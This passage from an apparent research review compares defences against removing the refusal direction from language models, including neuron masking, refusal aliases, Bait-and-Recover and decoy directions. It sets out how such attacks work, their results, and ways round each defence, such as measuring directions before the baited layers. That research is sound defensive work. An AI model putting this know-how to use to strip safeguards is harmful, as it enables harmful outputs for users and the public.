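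The form of the training answers therefore changes the geometry of refusal. But a signal spread over many layers isn't necessarily spread over many directions, and refusal removal deletes a direction from every layer at once. Nguyen and colleagues also traced which parts of the network caused the refusals, and found that one MLP in the last layer had the dominant effect in the Llama trained on reasoning. Whether that model's refusal counts as distributed depends on the measurement used.

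Wording can also complicate comparisons of over-refusal. They counted refusals by matching phrases from a list. By this count, Gemma refused 36% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests after plain training and 0.8% after training on reasoning. The second model may be less cautious, or it may refuse in words that were not on the list.

Removing several directions at once would test more directly whether the signal has spread. Coalson and Hong did this with the ten directions in their defence, but nobody has reported doing it for Extended Refusal. An attacker could measure directions in the prompt and after the overview, then remove one, two, five and finally ten of them. Refusals would decline gradually as more directions were removed if the signal had spread, whereas removing a single direction from the later position would stop most refusals if it had only moved.

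Further training runs could separate the effects of length and variety. Four models would be trained to refuse the same requests, using either short or long refusals, with either a single opening or many. Extended refusals usually begin with the topic, so their first words already vary. Labunets's results suggest that varied openings alone could provide some of the protection. If so, a developer could get that part of the protection from short refusals, without making users read long ones.

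The results for Extended Refusal so far cover three models of at most 7 billion parameters and one kind of refusal removal. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier evaluations and list no comparisons with rival defences and no repeated training runs for it. They did not include it in their own benchmark. Abu Shairah and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work on refusal removal, although Yu and colleagues had published ReFAT in 2024. The method needs only 10,000 examples and ordinary fine-tuning, so comparing it directly with ReFAT or DeepRefusal would take little compute.

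## Spreading safety through pretraining data and neurons

Longer refusals and varied openings change the wording of refusals, but developers can also make safety less concentrated without changing the wording. They can build safety into pretraining, so that the model is trained on many kinds of text about harm before it learns to refuse. They can also disable the neurons that support refusals and train the rest of the network to refuse without them. One research group has tested the pretraining approach against removal of a refusal direction. The neuron approach comes from work on a different attack, which disables individual neurons, and resistance to that attack poorly predicts resistance to direction removal.

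### Four ingredients of safer pretraining data

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue that safety training applied at the end is brittle because unsafe patterns learned in pretraining are hard to remove. They trained a classifier to score web text for safety, with 0 for safe text and 4 or 5 for the most harmful, and released versions of a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, trained on different mixtures of four ingredients:

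- Filtering keeps only text with a score of 0.
- Rephrasing turns unsafe text into educational or cautionary material.
- Metatags label text as harmful or safe.
- Refusal examples are dialogues in which the assistant declines a request.

*Safety Pretraining* measured attack success after fine-tuning the models on harmless school mathematics, which can accidentally weaken refusals. Rephrased data lowered attack success, refusal examples lowered it further, and the largest improvement came from adding a fifth ingredient, moral education data. The paper argues that removing risk is not enough to make a model robust.

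Fine-tuning on harmless data is a much milder test than deleting the refusal direction, but the same pretraining methods might help there too. A model trained on many texts that treat burglary as something to prevent may learn associations, besides refusal, that make its answers cautious, and these could lie along other directions.

### Removing a direction from the pretrained models

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested this idea on six of the released versions and, for comparison, four widely used chat models: the standard SmolLM2, GLM-4 9B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured and removed a direction separately for each model, then gave the originals and the edited copies 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was a refusal.

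| Pretraining data | Refusals of harmful prompts after the edit |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Filtered text | Fell |
| Filtered and rephrased text | Fell on many prompts, from the highest starting level |
| The same with metatags | Stayed high, with a small change |
| The same with refusal examples | Fell less than without them |
| All four ingredients | Stayed high, with the smallest change of the six |

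Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout. The model trained on filtered and rephrased text looked the safest before the refusal signal was removed, but it lost many of its refusals afterwards. A developer who tested only the intact models would have ranked it too highly.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that stages with only rephrasing or only refusals are easy to neutralise, while combinations are more robust. The results support the claim about rephrasing, but none of the six mixtures contained only refusal examples. The one mixture with refusal examples also included filtered and rephrased text, and it held up fairly well. The closest to a refusal-only model is the standard SmolLM2, which had no safety pretraining and whose refusals fell sharply.

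The evidence for the full combination may also be confounded by a difference in instruction training, the stage that follows pretraining. The names of the released checkpoints suggest that the model with all four ingredients went through a later version of that training, which could explain some of its advantage.

### How strong the attack was

Agnihotri and colleagues describe finding the direction they removed by subtracting each class's average from its activations, pooling the two classes, and taking the axis along which the pooled activations vary most. This direction is not the difference in means, which the subtraction eliminates. In the two-number example, the averages of (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones both become (0, 0), so their difference of (3, 4) is gone before the axis is chosen. Only the variation within each class remains, and it could reflect topic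 or length as easily as refusal.

The edit suppressed refusals in several models, most of all in Llama 3.3, so the axis it found must sometimes have mattered for refusal. But Qwen3-14B, an ordinary chat model, lost none. A model can therefore keep its refusals because the edit removed an axis that matters little for refusal, and the same could be true of the models with metatags. Pretraining on varied data may make this more likely by adding other large sources of variation within each class. Removing the difference in means from the same six models would show whether their refusals are more robust.

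The sample is also small, and the study reports no error bars. If a model refuses 40 of 50 harmful prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so only large gaps between mixtures are good evidence of a real difference.

Counting refusals may also understate the benefit of filtering, because the judge recorded any attempt to fulfil a request, even a partial one, as a non-refusal. A model that has never read detailed harmful text might stop refusing after the edit but still give answers of little use. Scoring how useful the answers were would capture that benefit, although 1.7-billion-parameter models seldom give expert answers on any subject.

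### Models as judges of refusals

Agnihotri and colleagues also asked whether a model could monitor itself by identifying which of its own answers were refusals. They checked the automated judges against two people, who labelled all 20 systems' answers to ten prompts and agreed on 195 of the 200. GPT-5's refusal counts correlated with the human counts at about 0.98. The correlation was 0.79 for GLM-4 and 0.75 for a search for refusal phrases, while the smaller open models were weaker or inconsistent. Many errors involved answers that opened with a warning and then gave real guidance.

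The open models were poor judges of their own family's answers. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all responses to harmful prompts as refusals, including ones that GPT-5 marked as compliance. Qwen3 likewise labelled all or nearly all responses as refusals. Several models instead counted too few refusals for edited copies.

The reported comparison used only unedited models as judges. It shows that an original model often misclassifies the answers of its edited copy, which is reason enough not to use the original as a monitor. It does not test the researchers' conclusion that models fail to recognise their own refusals after the edit, because an edited model judging itself could do better or worse.

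### Removing neurons and removing directions

Retraining from scratch is too expensive for most developers, so two groups tried to spread safety at the fine-tuning stage instead. Both worked with neurons. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers that an MLP computes before it writes to the residual stream. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a fixed output vector $\mathbf{w}_i$, the MLP's output is

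$$\mathbf{o} = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

and the part of it along the refusal direction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{o} = \sum_i a_i\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i)$$

Disabling neuron $j$ sets $a_j$ to zero, which removes one term of the second sum and the rest of that neuron's output. Removing the direction makes every $\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i$ zero, so the whole sum becomes zero no matter how many neurons contributed to it, but the rest of each neuron's output remains.

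Suppose a model marks harmful requests by adding the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, to its activations. If one neuron writes the whole vector, disabling that neuron removes the signal. If five neurons each write (0.6, 0.8), disabling one leaves four fifths of the signal. Deleting the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the activations removes the whole signal in both cases, because (3, 4) lies along that direction.

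To survive the deletion in this simple picture, the model would have to use different directions for different requests. It did so in the stable-rank example, where the shifts were (2, 0) and (0, 2) and deleting their average left differences that later layers could still use. But if a single neuron produced each shift, an attacker could remove both by disabling the two neurons, so redundancy that protects against one attack may not protect against the other.

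### Distributed Safety Alignment

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, call their method Distributed Safety Alignment, or DSA. It has four steps:

1. Give the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and score each MLP neuron by how much disabling it would raise the loss on the refusal.
2. Disable the 8,000 neurons with the highest scores for the whole of training, and a random 15% of the others at each step.
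3. Train the MLP weights to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones under these conditions.
4. Switch every neuron back on and release the model.

Testing every neuron separately would take far too long, so the score uses the gradient of the refusal loss $L$, averaged over tokens and examples:

$$S_i = \text{average of}\;\max\!\Big(0,\; -a_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\Big)$$

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and the gradient of the loss at that activation is −0.3, setting the activation to zero should raise the loss by about 0.6, so the neuron scores 0.6. If the gradient is +0.3, setting the activation to zero would lower the loss, so the neuron scores 0.

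The fixed mask forces the model to find replacements for its main refusal neurons, and the random mask is there to stop it from settling on a few new ones. Let $c_j$ be neuron $j$'s contribution to the model's preference for refusing. Randomly disabling neurons with probability $p$, and scaling up the rest to compensate, gives the total a variance of

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

With $p = 0.15$, a total of 10 from a single neuron has a variance of 0.176 × 100 = 17.6, while ten neurons contributing 1 each have a variance of 1.76. The training loss penalises this variance, so it favours many small contributions. But the penalty is the same whether the ten neurons all write along the refusal direction or along different ones.

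### What DSA achieved against neuron removal

Xie, Shi and colleagues attacked each finished model by re-ranking its neurons and disabling about 3,700 of them. In the strongest version of this attack, the original Qwen2.5-7B answered 279 of 313 harmful requests. SafeNeuron, a rival method that freezes safety neurons during training, reduced that to 183, and DSA reduced it to 9.

Variants of DSA that left out one or both kinds of masking answered 21 to 38 requests. One of these variants was plain fine-tuning with no neurons disabled, which therefore accounts for at least 241 of the 270 requests by which DSA improved on the original model, or 89%. Disabling neurons added only a little, and the researchers chose how many to mask with the help of the same test. With 20,000 neurons masked instead of 8,000, the model answered 25 requests.

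A model that refuses everything also answers no harmful requests. With only 1,000 neurons masked, the model answered none of the harmful requests after the attack, but it answered only 32.5% of harmless ones. With the chosen setting, it answered every harmless request in that check. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals rose only from 4.0% to 4.8%, and the model's score on school mathematics rose from 73.6 to 80.7.

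The protection also lasted when the attacker ranked the neurons again and disabled more of them. After two further rounds, with over 10,000 neurons disabled, the model answered 39 requests.

### DSA against removal of the refusal direction

Xie, Shi and colleagues did test direction removal, as one of three attacks that DSA's training had not used. These are the numbers of harmful requests answered out of 313, for the original model and then for DSA:

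| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling neurons chosen by gradients | 238 → 9 | 305 → 15 |
| Disabling neurons chosen by a weight-pruning method | 87 → 4 | 303 → 9 |
| Removing the refusal direction | 299 → 289 | 133 → 17 |

On Qwen, DSA gave almost no protection from the third attack, which removes a single direction. The model had withstood the loss of thousands of neurons, but it answered 92% of harmful requests after this attack. The researchers call DSA "competitive" here, but that is true only in that the rival methods did no better. DSA's failure would be expected if the replacement neurons wrote along the same direction as the old ones, although nobody has checked whether they do.

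The Llama result is much better, but harder to credit to DSA's design. Before any defence, the attack succeeded on only 42% of requests, compared with 96% for Qwen. Ordinary safety training with no disabled neurons reduced the number of successful attacks from 133 to 55. DSA reduced it to 17, but the researchers compared DSA with plain fine-tuning only under neuron removal, so it is unknown how much of that drop came from the masking.

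### NeuronGuard

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) is meant for developers who fine-tune a model for a task, such as classifying film reviews, and want to release it with robust refusals. The method trains a simple classifier in each layer to tell harmful from harmless requests by their activations. It counts the 5% of neurons with the largest weights towards "harmful" as safety neurons, then disables them during fine-tuning and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. After every 200 steps, it fits new classifiers and picks a new set of neurons, to keep up as safety moves to other neurons.

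These neurons predict harm but may not cause refusals. DSA's score measures causation more directly because it estimates a neuron's effect on the refusal itself. However, DSA selects its neurons only once. When Gao and colleagues fixed the set in advance, attack success under neuron removal rose from 4% to 29% on Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that refusal can come to depend on different neurons during training.

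The safety loss has three terms. With $x$ for a harmful request, $y$ for a refusal, $P$ for the intact model and $P_{\text{off}}$ for the model with its safety neurons disabled, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = -\log P(y\mid x)\;-\;\log P_{\text{off}}(y\mid x)\;+\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{off}}\,\|\,P\big)$$

The last term keeps the two versions' output probabilities close together. The gradient of this loss often conflicts with the gradient of the developer's task. When it does, NeuronGuard picks one of the two gradients at random and removes the part that opposes the other. For example, if the task gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1), correcting the task gradient gives (0.5, 0.5), which no longer opposes the safety gradient.

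Gao and colleagues report averages over ten random seeds. After fine-tuning on film reviews, these were the attack success rates when an attacker disabled safety neurons:

| Model | No defence | SafeNeuron | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 21% | 2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 81% | 28% | 2% |

NeuronGuard cut the success rates of five kinds of jailbreak prompt from 15–41% to 1% or less. On Llama, two attackers who knew the defence did slightly better than the standard attacker. One used NeuronGuard's own classifiers to find and disable neurons over five rounds, and succeeded on 9% of requests. The other searched with nonlinear classifiers and succeeded on 5%.

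Refusal training alone left attack success at 71% on Llama, so it helped far less here than in the DSA study. The two studies use different attacks, and DSA updates about three quarters of the model's parameters while NeuronGuard trains a low-rank adapter. More surprisingly, without the KL term, disabling the safety neurons during refusal training gave 78%, no better than refusal training alone. This step is meant to spread the refusal signal, but it did not work by itself.

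The loss in task accuracy was usually small, such as one point for film reviews on Llama, but reached seven points for school mathematics on Qwen. The evaluation measures only task accuracy and harmful answers, so it would not show whether a model had begun to refuse ordinary requests. Such refusals are a real risk because the only harmless examples with target answers come from the developer's task.

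### What NeuronGuard's guarantee assumes

Gao and colleagues also prove that their method lowers an upper bound on attack success. They assume that the attacker can alter only the safety neurons, and that each one the defence has not disabled gives the attacker an independent chance $\alpha$ of success. With $s$ safety neurons, of which training finds and disables a fraction $\rho$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds falls from

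$$1-(1-\alpha)^{s}\quad\text{to}\quad 1-(1-\alpha)^{(1-\rho)s}$$

With 100 safety neurons, $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.8$, it falls from 87% to 33%. The proof also requires that disabling the neurons barely changes the model's outputs.

The guarantee lowers the upper limit on an attack's success rate, though the actual rate may not fall. The calculation also assumes that an attacker can't tamper with the disabled neurons, but they are disabled only during training. They work again in the released model, where an attacker can tamper with all 100 neurons.

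These assumptions don't cover direction removal, because it alters the output of every neuron that writes along the direction. Gao and colleagues didn't test it either, since none of their attacks removes a direction. DSA's results on Qwen show that a model can resist neuron removal very strongly and direction removal hardly at all, and NeuronGuard's results don't rule out the same outcome.

NeuronGuard makes that outcome more likely by training the model to answer every harmful request with the same refusal template. Labunets's analysis suggests that such uniform refusals would tend to concentrate the refusal signal along one direction, even as the signal spreads across more neurons.

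## Disguising the signal and repairing its effect: refusal aliases and Bait-and-Recover

The defences above leave the refusal direction easy to measure and try to keep the model refusing after an attacker deletes it. A defender can instead interfere with the measurement, so that the attacker deletes a direction that matters less for refusal. Two methods from 2026 do this by changing the activations where an attacker reads them, then correcting the change later in the network so that the model behaves much as before.

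This is possible because the attacker averages activations over many requests, while the model's later layers compute an answer from each request's activations. A defender can cancel or relabel a signal in the residual stream as long as later layers compensate. But those layers receive no other input, so the altered activations must still differ in some way between harmful and harmless requests, even if the disguise defeats a particular measurement.

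### How refusal aliases work

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) proposes AMRA, which replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes, or aliases. AMRA edits the weights once, before release, without fine-tuning.

AMRA first looks for the layers that matter for refusal. It deletes each layer's refusal direction from that layer alone and checks whether the model then answers more harmful requests. In the selected layers, it edits the two matrices that write to the residual stream, at the end of the attention step and at the end of the MLP. It records what each matrix writes for harmful and harmless requests, and finds the few directions that account for most of the difference. With these directions as the rows of a matrix $R$ and the same number of random vectors as the rows of $A$, the edited matrix is

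$$\tilde{W} = W + (A-R)^\top R\,W$$

The edit has low rank, which means that it acts on only a few directions of the output. With one refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and one alias $\mathbf{a}$, an output $\mathbf{o}$ becomes

$$\tilde{\mathbf{o}} = \mathbf{o} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{o})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} + (\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{o})\,\mathbf{a}$$

The subtraction is the same projection an attacker uses. The last term adds the deleted amount back along the alias. In the two-number example, the averages (5, 5) and (2, 1) have components of 7 and 2 along the refusal direction. With the alias (1, 0), they become (0.8, −0.6) + 7 × (1, 0) = (7.8, −0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) + 2 × (1, 0) = (2.8, −0.6). The difference in means changes from (3, 4) to (5, 0).

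Moving the refusal signal to an alias does not weaken it. On Llama-3-8B, the entries of each alias have a standard deviation of 0.025, so an alias with 4,096 entries has a typical length of 0.025 × √4,096 = 1.6, compared with 1 for the direction it replaces.

A single alias wouldn't help against an attacker who measures the finished model, because the attacker would find (5, 0) and could make the averages equal again by deleting that direction. Any protection has to come from using a different alias in each matrix. Suppose two layers each write a difference of 5 units along the refusal direction. In the original model, deleting that direction removes both differences. With the aliases (1, 0) and (0, 1), the layers write (5, 0) and (0, 5). An attacker who measures after the earlier layer and deletes (1, 0) everywhere leaves the later layer's signal intact. But an attacker who measures after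 both layers finds (5, 5). Deleting that direction leaves (2.5, −2.5) from the earlier layer and (−2.5, 2.5) from the later one. These cancel, so no difference reaches the rest of the network. How much the aliases help therefore depends on where the attacker measures and which layers produce the refusal.

Truong doesn't specify whether AMRA centres the recorded outputs on one shared average or on separate averages for harmful and harmless requests before comparing the two classes. Separate averages would remove the difference in means before the comparison, as happened in Agnihotri and colleagues' attack, and AMRA might then disguise some other variation between requests.

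### Correcting the matrices that read the signal

Later layers still expect the old signal. AMRA therefore edits the matrices that read from the residual stream, which are the input matrices of the attention step and the MLP, and the final matrix that turns activations into token probabilities. It runs the same prompts through the model with and without the aliases and records what each reading matrix receives. From these records it calculates a matrix $M$ that approximately turns an altered activation back into the original one:

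$$W_{\text{new}} = W + WM, \qquad \mathbf{x}_{\text{altered}} + M\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{altered}} \approx \mathbf{x}_{\text{original}}$$

When the approximation holds, $W_{\text{new}}$ gives nearly the same output for the altered activation as $W$ gave for the original. In the example, $M$ must map (7.8, −0.6) back to (5, 5) and (2.8, −0.6) back to (2, 1). The aliases stay in the residual stream, where an attacker will measure them, and each reading matrix converts them back separately.

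The translation can't be exact. For Llama, AMRA used one alias per writing matrix in layers 9 to 31 and limited corrections to eight directions. If it edited both writing matrices in all 23 layers, 46 aliases had accumulated by the end of the network. For Gemma 2 9B, it used four aliases per matrix in layers 9 to 41 and limited corrections to 16 directions, which gives 264 aliases on the same assumption. The aliases' contributions may rise and fall together, so a few directions could correct much of the change. Whatever they miss disturbs the model's ordinary computation.

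### What the aliases achieved

Truong removed the refusal direction from both models, with and without AMRA, measuring the direction again on the defended versions. The school mathematics test is GSM8K.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with AMRA | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B with AMRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score before removal | 10.03 | 10.24 | 7.12 | 7.20 |
| Refusal score after removal | 5.69 | 7.85 | −16.01 | −1.31 |
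| MMLU | 69.1% | 68.8% | 74.1% | 69.3% |
| School mathematics | 70.2% | 68.8% | 56.2% | 33.6% |

AMRA raised the refusal score after removal by 2.16 points on Llama and by 14.70 on Gemma. These gains are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define the score. It falls below zero, so it can't be a percentage, but it could be the log-odds of opening with a refusal, a natural measure with this kind of range. In that case, the undefended Llama would still have had a 99.7% chance of refusing after the attack, and AMRA would have raised it to 99.96%. On Gemma, the chance would have risen from almost nothing to about 21%. If so, the attack on Llama was too weak to test the defence, and the attack on Gemma mostly succeeded despite it.

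The paper's rates of harmful answers don't settle the matter, because they probably describe the models before the attack. The rates are 1 to 2% on HarmBench for both models, with or without AMRA, and an undefended Gemma that had lost its refusals would surely have answered more often.

The models also lost different amounts of capability. Llama lost 0.35 points on MMLU and 1.4 in mathematics. Gemma lost about five points on MMLU and 22.6 in mathematics, which was two fifths of its original mathematics score. Truong calls Gemma's loss moderate and attributes it to the larger number of aliases per matrix. Brugere and colleagues later found that several other models gave garbled or evasive answers when AMRA was applied.

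*LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, Truong's abstract of the same work, identifies the Llama model as Llama-3.1-8B. It describes the gain on Gemma as the largest among the defences tested, but the full results contradict this. AlphaSteer, a rival that steers activations towards refusal, raised Gemma's score after removal from −16.01 to 0.88, a gain of 16.9 points. It did even more damage, though, reducing the mathematics score to 16.8%.

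An automated search chose AMRA's layers, number of aliases and other settings. The search's targets included refusals after an attack and MMLU scores, so the results partly reflect tuning to the test. Truong tried only one kind of removal and lists nonlinear classifiers and repeated searches as attacks that might get past the aliases. Truong also notes that AMRA makes the refusal signal harder to find without making refusal stronger.

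### How Bait-and-Recover works

*Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea over fewer layers. AMRA leaves its aliases in the residual stream, but Bait-and-Recover alters the stream after one layer and repairs it in the next. An attacker who reads the activations between the two layers sees altered values, while later layers receive values close to the originals.

The alteration comes from a bait adapter, a low-rank adapter on the matrix at the end of a layer's MLP. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector that this matrix receives, the adapter adds

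$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = e^{\gamma}\,B A\,\mathbf{h}$$

to the layer's output. Each row of $A$ is a detector that responds to some feature of $\mathbf{h}$, each column of $B$ is the direction written in response, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. One detector starts out aligned with the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and its output points against the refusal direction, so it cancels part of the refusal signal. Another writes a random direction perpendicular to the refusal direction, as a side signal for the layer that makes the repair. Training keeps the detectors fixed and adjusts only the outputs and the strength.

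Cancelling part of the signal can also rotate the direction the attacker measures. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages differ by 5 units along the refusal direction and by 2 units along a perpendicular one, perhaps because the requests cover different topics. The difference in means then has a cosine similarity of 5/√29 = 0.93 with the refusal direction, and deleting the measured direction shrinks a signal along the refusal direction to 37% of its length. If the bait cancels 4 of the 5 units, the similarity falls to 1/√5 = 0.45. The attacker then mostly deletes the difference in topic, and a signal along the refusal direction keeps 89% of its length.

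The next layer has recovery adapters on both matrices that write to the residual stream. They start out writing the opposite of the bait's outputs. Training then adjusts them to also correct whatever that layer's attention step and MLP computed from the altered activations.

The researchers put baits in a band of 21 consecutive layers in three of their four test models, and in 15 layers of the smallest. Most layers in the band therefore have to repair one bait and add another, so the researchers train in two passes. The first pass trains baits in every second layer and merges the adapters into the weights. The second starts from the merged model, adds baits to the remaining layers, and keeps the repaired activations close to those of the merged model. The released model has no separate adapters and runs like any other.

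### The three losses and gradient routing

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The Fisher loss reduces the separation between harmful and harmless requests where the attacker reads it. For each bait layer, it is

$$F = \frac{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}\|^2}{V_{\text{harmful}} + V_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where $V$ is the sum of the variances of all the entries of the activation. This is similar to separability, but it counts distance and scatter in every direction instead of only along the refusal direction.

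The recovery loss compares the activations after the repair with the clean model's activations for the same text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \text{average of}\;\frac{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{defended}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{clean}}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{clean}}\|^2}$$

The visibility loss keeps the bait from becoming too small to affect the attacker's measurement. It applies a penalty whenever the bait changes an activation by less than 20% of its length:

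$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} = \text{average of}\;\max\!\Big(0,\; 0.20 - \frac{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{baited}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{clean}}\|}{\|\mathbf{x}_{\text{clean}}\|}\Big)^2$$

The easiest way to reduce the recovery loss would be to remove the bait, since there would then be nothing to repair. Suppose the bait subtracts $b$ units of the refusal signal, the recovery adapter adds back $c$, and the recovery loss is $(b-c)^2$. Starting from $b = 4$ and $c = 0$, ordinary training would change both numbers at the same rate until they reached 2, removing half the bait. Bait-and-Recover therefore routes the gradients so that the recovery loss updates only the recovery adapters and the other two losses update only the bait. In the example, $b$ stays at 4 while $c$ rises to 4.

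On Qwen3-4B, the baits lowered $F$ by 26 to 46%, depending on the layer. After the repair, $F$ was only 3 to 17% lower than before. The training therefore had the intended effect, but an attacker could still see most of the separation. If the scatter stayed the same, lowering $F$ by a third would bring the two averages only 18% closer together. Most of the protection probably comes from turning the measured direction, though the researchers don't report how far it turned.

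### Scoring an attack with a KL budget

The test used an automated edit search, a program that tries many edits to the weights and looks for those that reduce refusals most while changing other behaviour little. A KL budget, which limits how far the model's outputs can shift from the original's, excludes edits that stop refusals by reducing the model to nonsense.

The program tries 200 edits. For each one, it counts how many of 100 harmful requests the edited model refuses and measures, as KL divergence, how far the edit shifts the model's output probabilities on 100 harmless requests. The score at a given KL budget is the lowest refusal rate among the edits within that budget. Suppose one edit leaves 90 refusals at a KL of 0.02, another leaves 40 at 0.08, and a third leaves 5 at 0.6. The model scores 90% at a budget of 0.05, 40% at 0.10 and 5% at 1.0. A higher score means a better defence,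 and a larger budget never raises the score.

If a model is choosing between two equally likely words, shifting the probabilities from 50/50 to about 71/29 gives a KL of 0.10 in natural logarithms, and shifting them to about 96/4 gives a KL of 1.0. A budget of 0.10 therefore allows only modest changes on average, while a budget of 1.0 allows large ones. The researchers chose 0.10 as their main budget because their defended models differed from the originals by a KL of 0.010 to 0.085 on general prompts, with little effect on benchmark scores.

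This method scores each edit on all 100 requests, unlike Kuo and colleagues' best-of-96 count. Setting a budget for damage also makes the attacker's trade-off between success rate and damage explicit. Muhamed and colleagues instead report the highest success rate in 200 trials of a similar search and measure the damage separately.

With 100 requests, a refusal rate of 78% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The search also selects the lowest of many noisy refusal counts and reports results on the same requests, so the attack looks slightly stronger than it would on new ones.

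### Results on Qwen3 and Gemma 3

These are the lowest refusal rates, in per cent, before and after the defence:

| Model | KL up to 0.05 | KL up to 0.10 | KL up to 0.20 | KL up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97 → 78 | 46 → 78 | 24 → 65 | 5 → 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 → 67 | 11 → 60 | 11 → 50 | 8 → 33 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17 → 84 | 5 → 67 | 3 → 64 | 2 → 64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 → 82 | 3 → 82 | 2 → 82 | 0 → 59 |
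| Average | 40.5 → 77.75 | 16.25 → 71.75 | 10 → 65.25 | 3.75 → 54 |

At the main budget, the best edit stopped about 84% of refusals on the undefended models and 28% on the defended ones. The protection weakened as the budget grew but remained substantial at a budget of 1.0 for three of the four models. Qwen3-8B did worst, still refusing 33% of requests.

At a KL budget of 0.05, the defended Qwen3-4B had a lower refusal rate than the original, 78% against 97%. The difference probably comes more from the search than from the model. On the original, the search found no edit with a KL below 0.075 that lowered the refusal rate below 97%, but it found one below 0.10 that lowered it to 46%. With only 200 trials, it may have missed effective edits at lower KL. On the defended model, it found an edit with a KL of 0.03 that lowered the rate to 78%, and nothing better up to 0.10. Repeating the search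 several times on each model would show whether the defended model is really weaker at this budget.

The program can measure one direction and delete it from every layer it edits, or use a separate direction for each layer. The table above takes the better result of the two. Separately, they gave these refusal rates at a budget of 0.10:

| Model | One direction for all layers | A separate direction for each layer |
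|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46 → 78 | 94 → 81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 → 60 | 99 → 88 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5 → 67 | 22 → 82 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26 → 83 | 3 → 82 |

On the three smaller models, attacking with a single direction still worked better after the defence than using a separate direction for each layer. The researchers call this the main remaining weakness. This may be because the baits cover only a band of middle and later layers, which begins at layer 14 in both Qwen models. An attacker could measure a direction before the band, where the activations are unaltered. If refusal uses much the same direction throughout the network, that direction would also work in the baited layers. An attack with a separate direction for each layer would have to rely on altered measurements in most layers. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

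The defence made both Qwen models easier to attack with separate directions. Qwen3-8B refused less often with the defence than without it at every budget from 0.03 to 1.0, and at 1.0 its refusal rate was 53% instead of 78%. This doesn't help an attacker who can choose the better method, since a single direction brought the undefended Qwen3-8B down to 8%. But it means the baits sometimes improve a measurement they were supposed to spoil.

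### What the test leaves open

The paper gives no refusal rates for the defended models before any attack, so it is hard to tell how much the search achieved. After the best edit, the defended Gemma 3 12B still refused 82% of requests at a KL of only 0.01, and the search found nothing better up to 0.5. The model might have resisted nearly every edit, or the defence might have slightly weakened its refusals, so that it refused only a little more than 82% of requests to begin with. The researchers also count refusals without checking whether the other answers were harmful or even coherent, so some of the remaining 18% may have been useless to an attacker.

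The loss in normal performance appears small. Scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, changed by at most 0.22 points. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell by 0.55 points on average, but by 3.9 on Gemma 3 1B. The researchers did not measure how often the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Such refusals could increase even when the average KL on general prompts is low, because these requests make up only a small part of ordinary use.

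*Bait-and-Recover* acknowledges that the defence is meant to stop attackers who want to keep the model nearly unchanged, and that looser budgets let the search find edits that get around it. It doesn't claim to protect against attackers who fine-tune the model on harmful examples. The paper doesn't compare the defence with others, and Brugere and colleagues finished their benchmark too early to include it. The 71.75% result therefore can't show whether it works better than, say, DeepRefusal, which was tested against different attacks on different models.

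The most serious limitation is that the search always estimated directions as a difference in means, which the baits were built to distort. The researchers mention geometric medians, which are less sensitive to extreme values than means, and methods that account for the scatter of the activations, but they tried none of them. Some such method could work, because the recovery adapters rely on activations that the attacker can also read to determine how much of the refusal signal to restore for each request.

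## Misdirecting the attacker's estimate: Decoy Direction Optimization

AMRA and Bait-and-Recover alter the refusal signal and rely on later layers to undo the alteration. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which Muhamed and colleagues proposed in 2026, leaves the signal in place and adds a much larger decoy signal. The decoy appears mostly on harmful requests and is perpendicular to the refusal direction. The difference in means then consists mostly of the decoy, so an attacker who deletes that difference should remove little of the refusal signal.

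On Llama-3-8B, the main version of the edit changes one neuron in each of layers 6 to 14 and no other weights. It needs only 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, so a hosting platform could apply it to a model that someone else trained.

### A neuron that writes the decoy

In the models that DDO protects, each MLP neuron takes two readings of its input $\mathbf{x}$, one with a gate vector $\mathbf{g}$ and one with a second vector $\mathbf{v}$. It multiplies them together and writes the result along an output vector $\mathbf{w}$:

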